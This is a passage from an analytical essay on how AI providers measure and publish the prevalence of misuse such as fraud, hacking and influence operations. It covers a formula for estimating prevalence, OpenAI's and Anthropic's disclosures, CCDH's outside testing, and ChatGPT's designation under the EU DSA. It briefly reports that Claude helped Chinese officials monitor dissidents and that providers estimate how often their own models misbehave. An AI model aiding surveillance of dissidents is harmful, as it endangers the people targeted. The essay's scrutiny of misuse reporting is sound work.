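prevalence = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate flags 0.509% of conversations. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.01%. If the true false positive rate is 0.49%, the estimate doubles to 0.02%, and if it is 0.51%, the estimate falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. When misuse is this rare, a small error in *f* makes the estimate unreliable, so a provider would need to measure *f* on a very large sample of harmless conversations.

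Both methods miss misuse that looks harmless in a single conversation, unless the provider samples whole accounts. Neither covers customers whose text the provider does not keep.

### What OpenAI has shared since 2022

In 2022, OpenAI raised the idea of sharing statistics on safety incidents, but it has only partly done so. Its paper on classifiers that year gave rates for a few kinds of content, such as self-harm, and the company now publishes child safety reports, EU figures and counts of referrals to the police. None of these shows how many people used its models for fraud, hacking or influence operations, or what share of all use those activities made up.

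The closest thing to a figure for fraud is OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to detect scams up to three times as often as they use it to scam others. OpenAI also mentioned millions of scam-detection interactions a month, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. If both statements use the same unit, scammers account for at least several hundred thousand interactions a month. This inference is rough because OpenAI has not explained how it counts either kind of use.

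OpenAI has published such estimates on other subjects. According to the blog jitendra.co, it reported that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has also estimated how often its own models misbehave, using roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model. It could probably estimate the rates of many kinds of misuse in the same way. OpenAI also regularly publishes data on how people use ChatGPT, called OpenAI Signals, to inform debate about AI's role in the economy.

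### Why providers publish what they do

Providers have reasons to publish individual cases rather than totals. A case usually ends with the provider stopping the offender, so publishing it makes the company look vigilant. A high total could alarm customers and legislators, and a low one could lead outsiders to suspect that the provider had missed most of the misuse. Pinterest measures prevalence daily but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

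Commercial interests can also affect which cases a provider publishes and how it describes them. In its reports on distillation, for example, Anthropic accuses its competitors. Such cases may still be true, but admissions that embarrass the provider deserve more trust. One example is Anthropic's admission that Claude helped Chinese officials monitor dissidents.

Anthropic replies that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use. It hopes its reports will help other developers recognise similar activity and give governments a clearer view of new threats. The reports have helped another developer in at least one case, when OpenAI used Anthropic's report on a fake-account service.

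The usefulness of individual cases is a reason to publish them, but it doesn't explain why providers don't publish totals. A hosting company can search for a suspicious domain without knowing how common such operations are, but a government deciding whether to spend more on countering fraud or foreign propaganda needs to know how common each one is. Providers have a good reason to keep recall figures for particular detectors private, since those figures would show offenders where safeguards are weakest. A yearly estimate of how common fraud is would give offenders little help.

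### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have mostly been limited to what they can test from an ordinary account. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful answers and reported them to OpenAI. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Such tests can show that a reporting system is failing, but not how often real users encounter or seek harmful answers. The outside teams that studied Claude conversations through Clio had far more data, but they needed Anthropic's permission.

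EU law may soon give outsiders stronger rights. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI must now assess the risks of its service, pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and give approved researchers access to data to study those risks.

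These duties start in January 2027, so in December 2026 no outside auditor or researcher can rely on them. It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT they cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on the search function, though they see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission can investigate related systems where applicable, according to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). How it interprets "related system" matters because a scammer who has ChatGPT translate messages to a victim may never use search.
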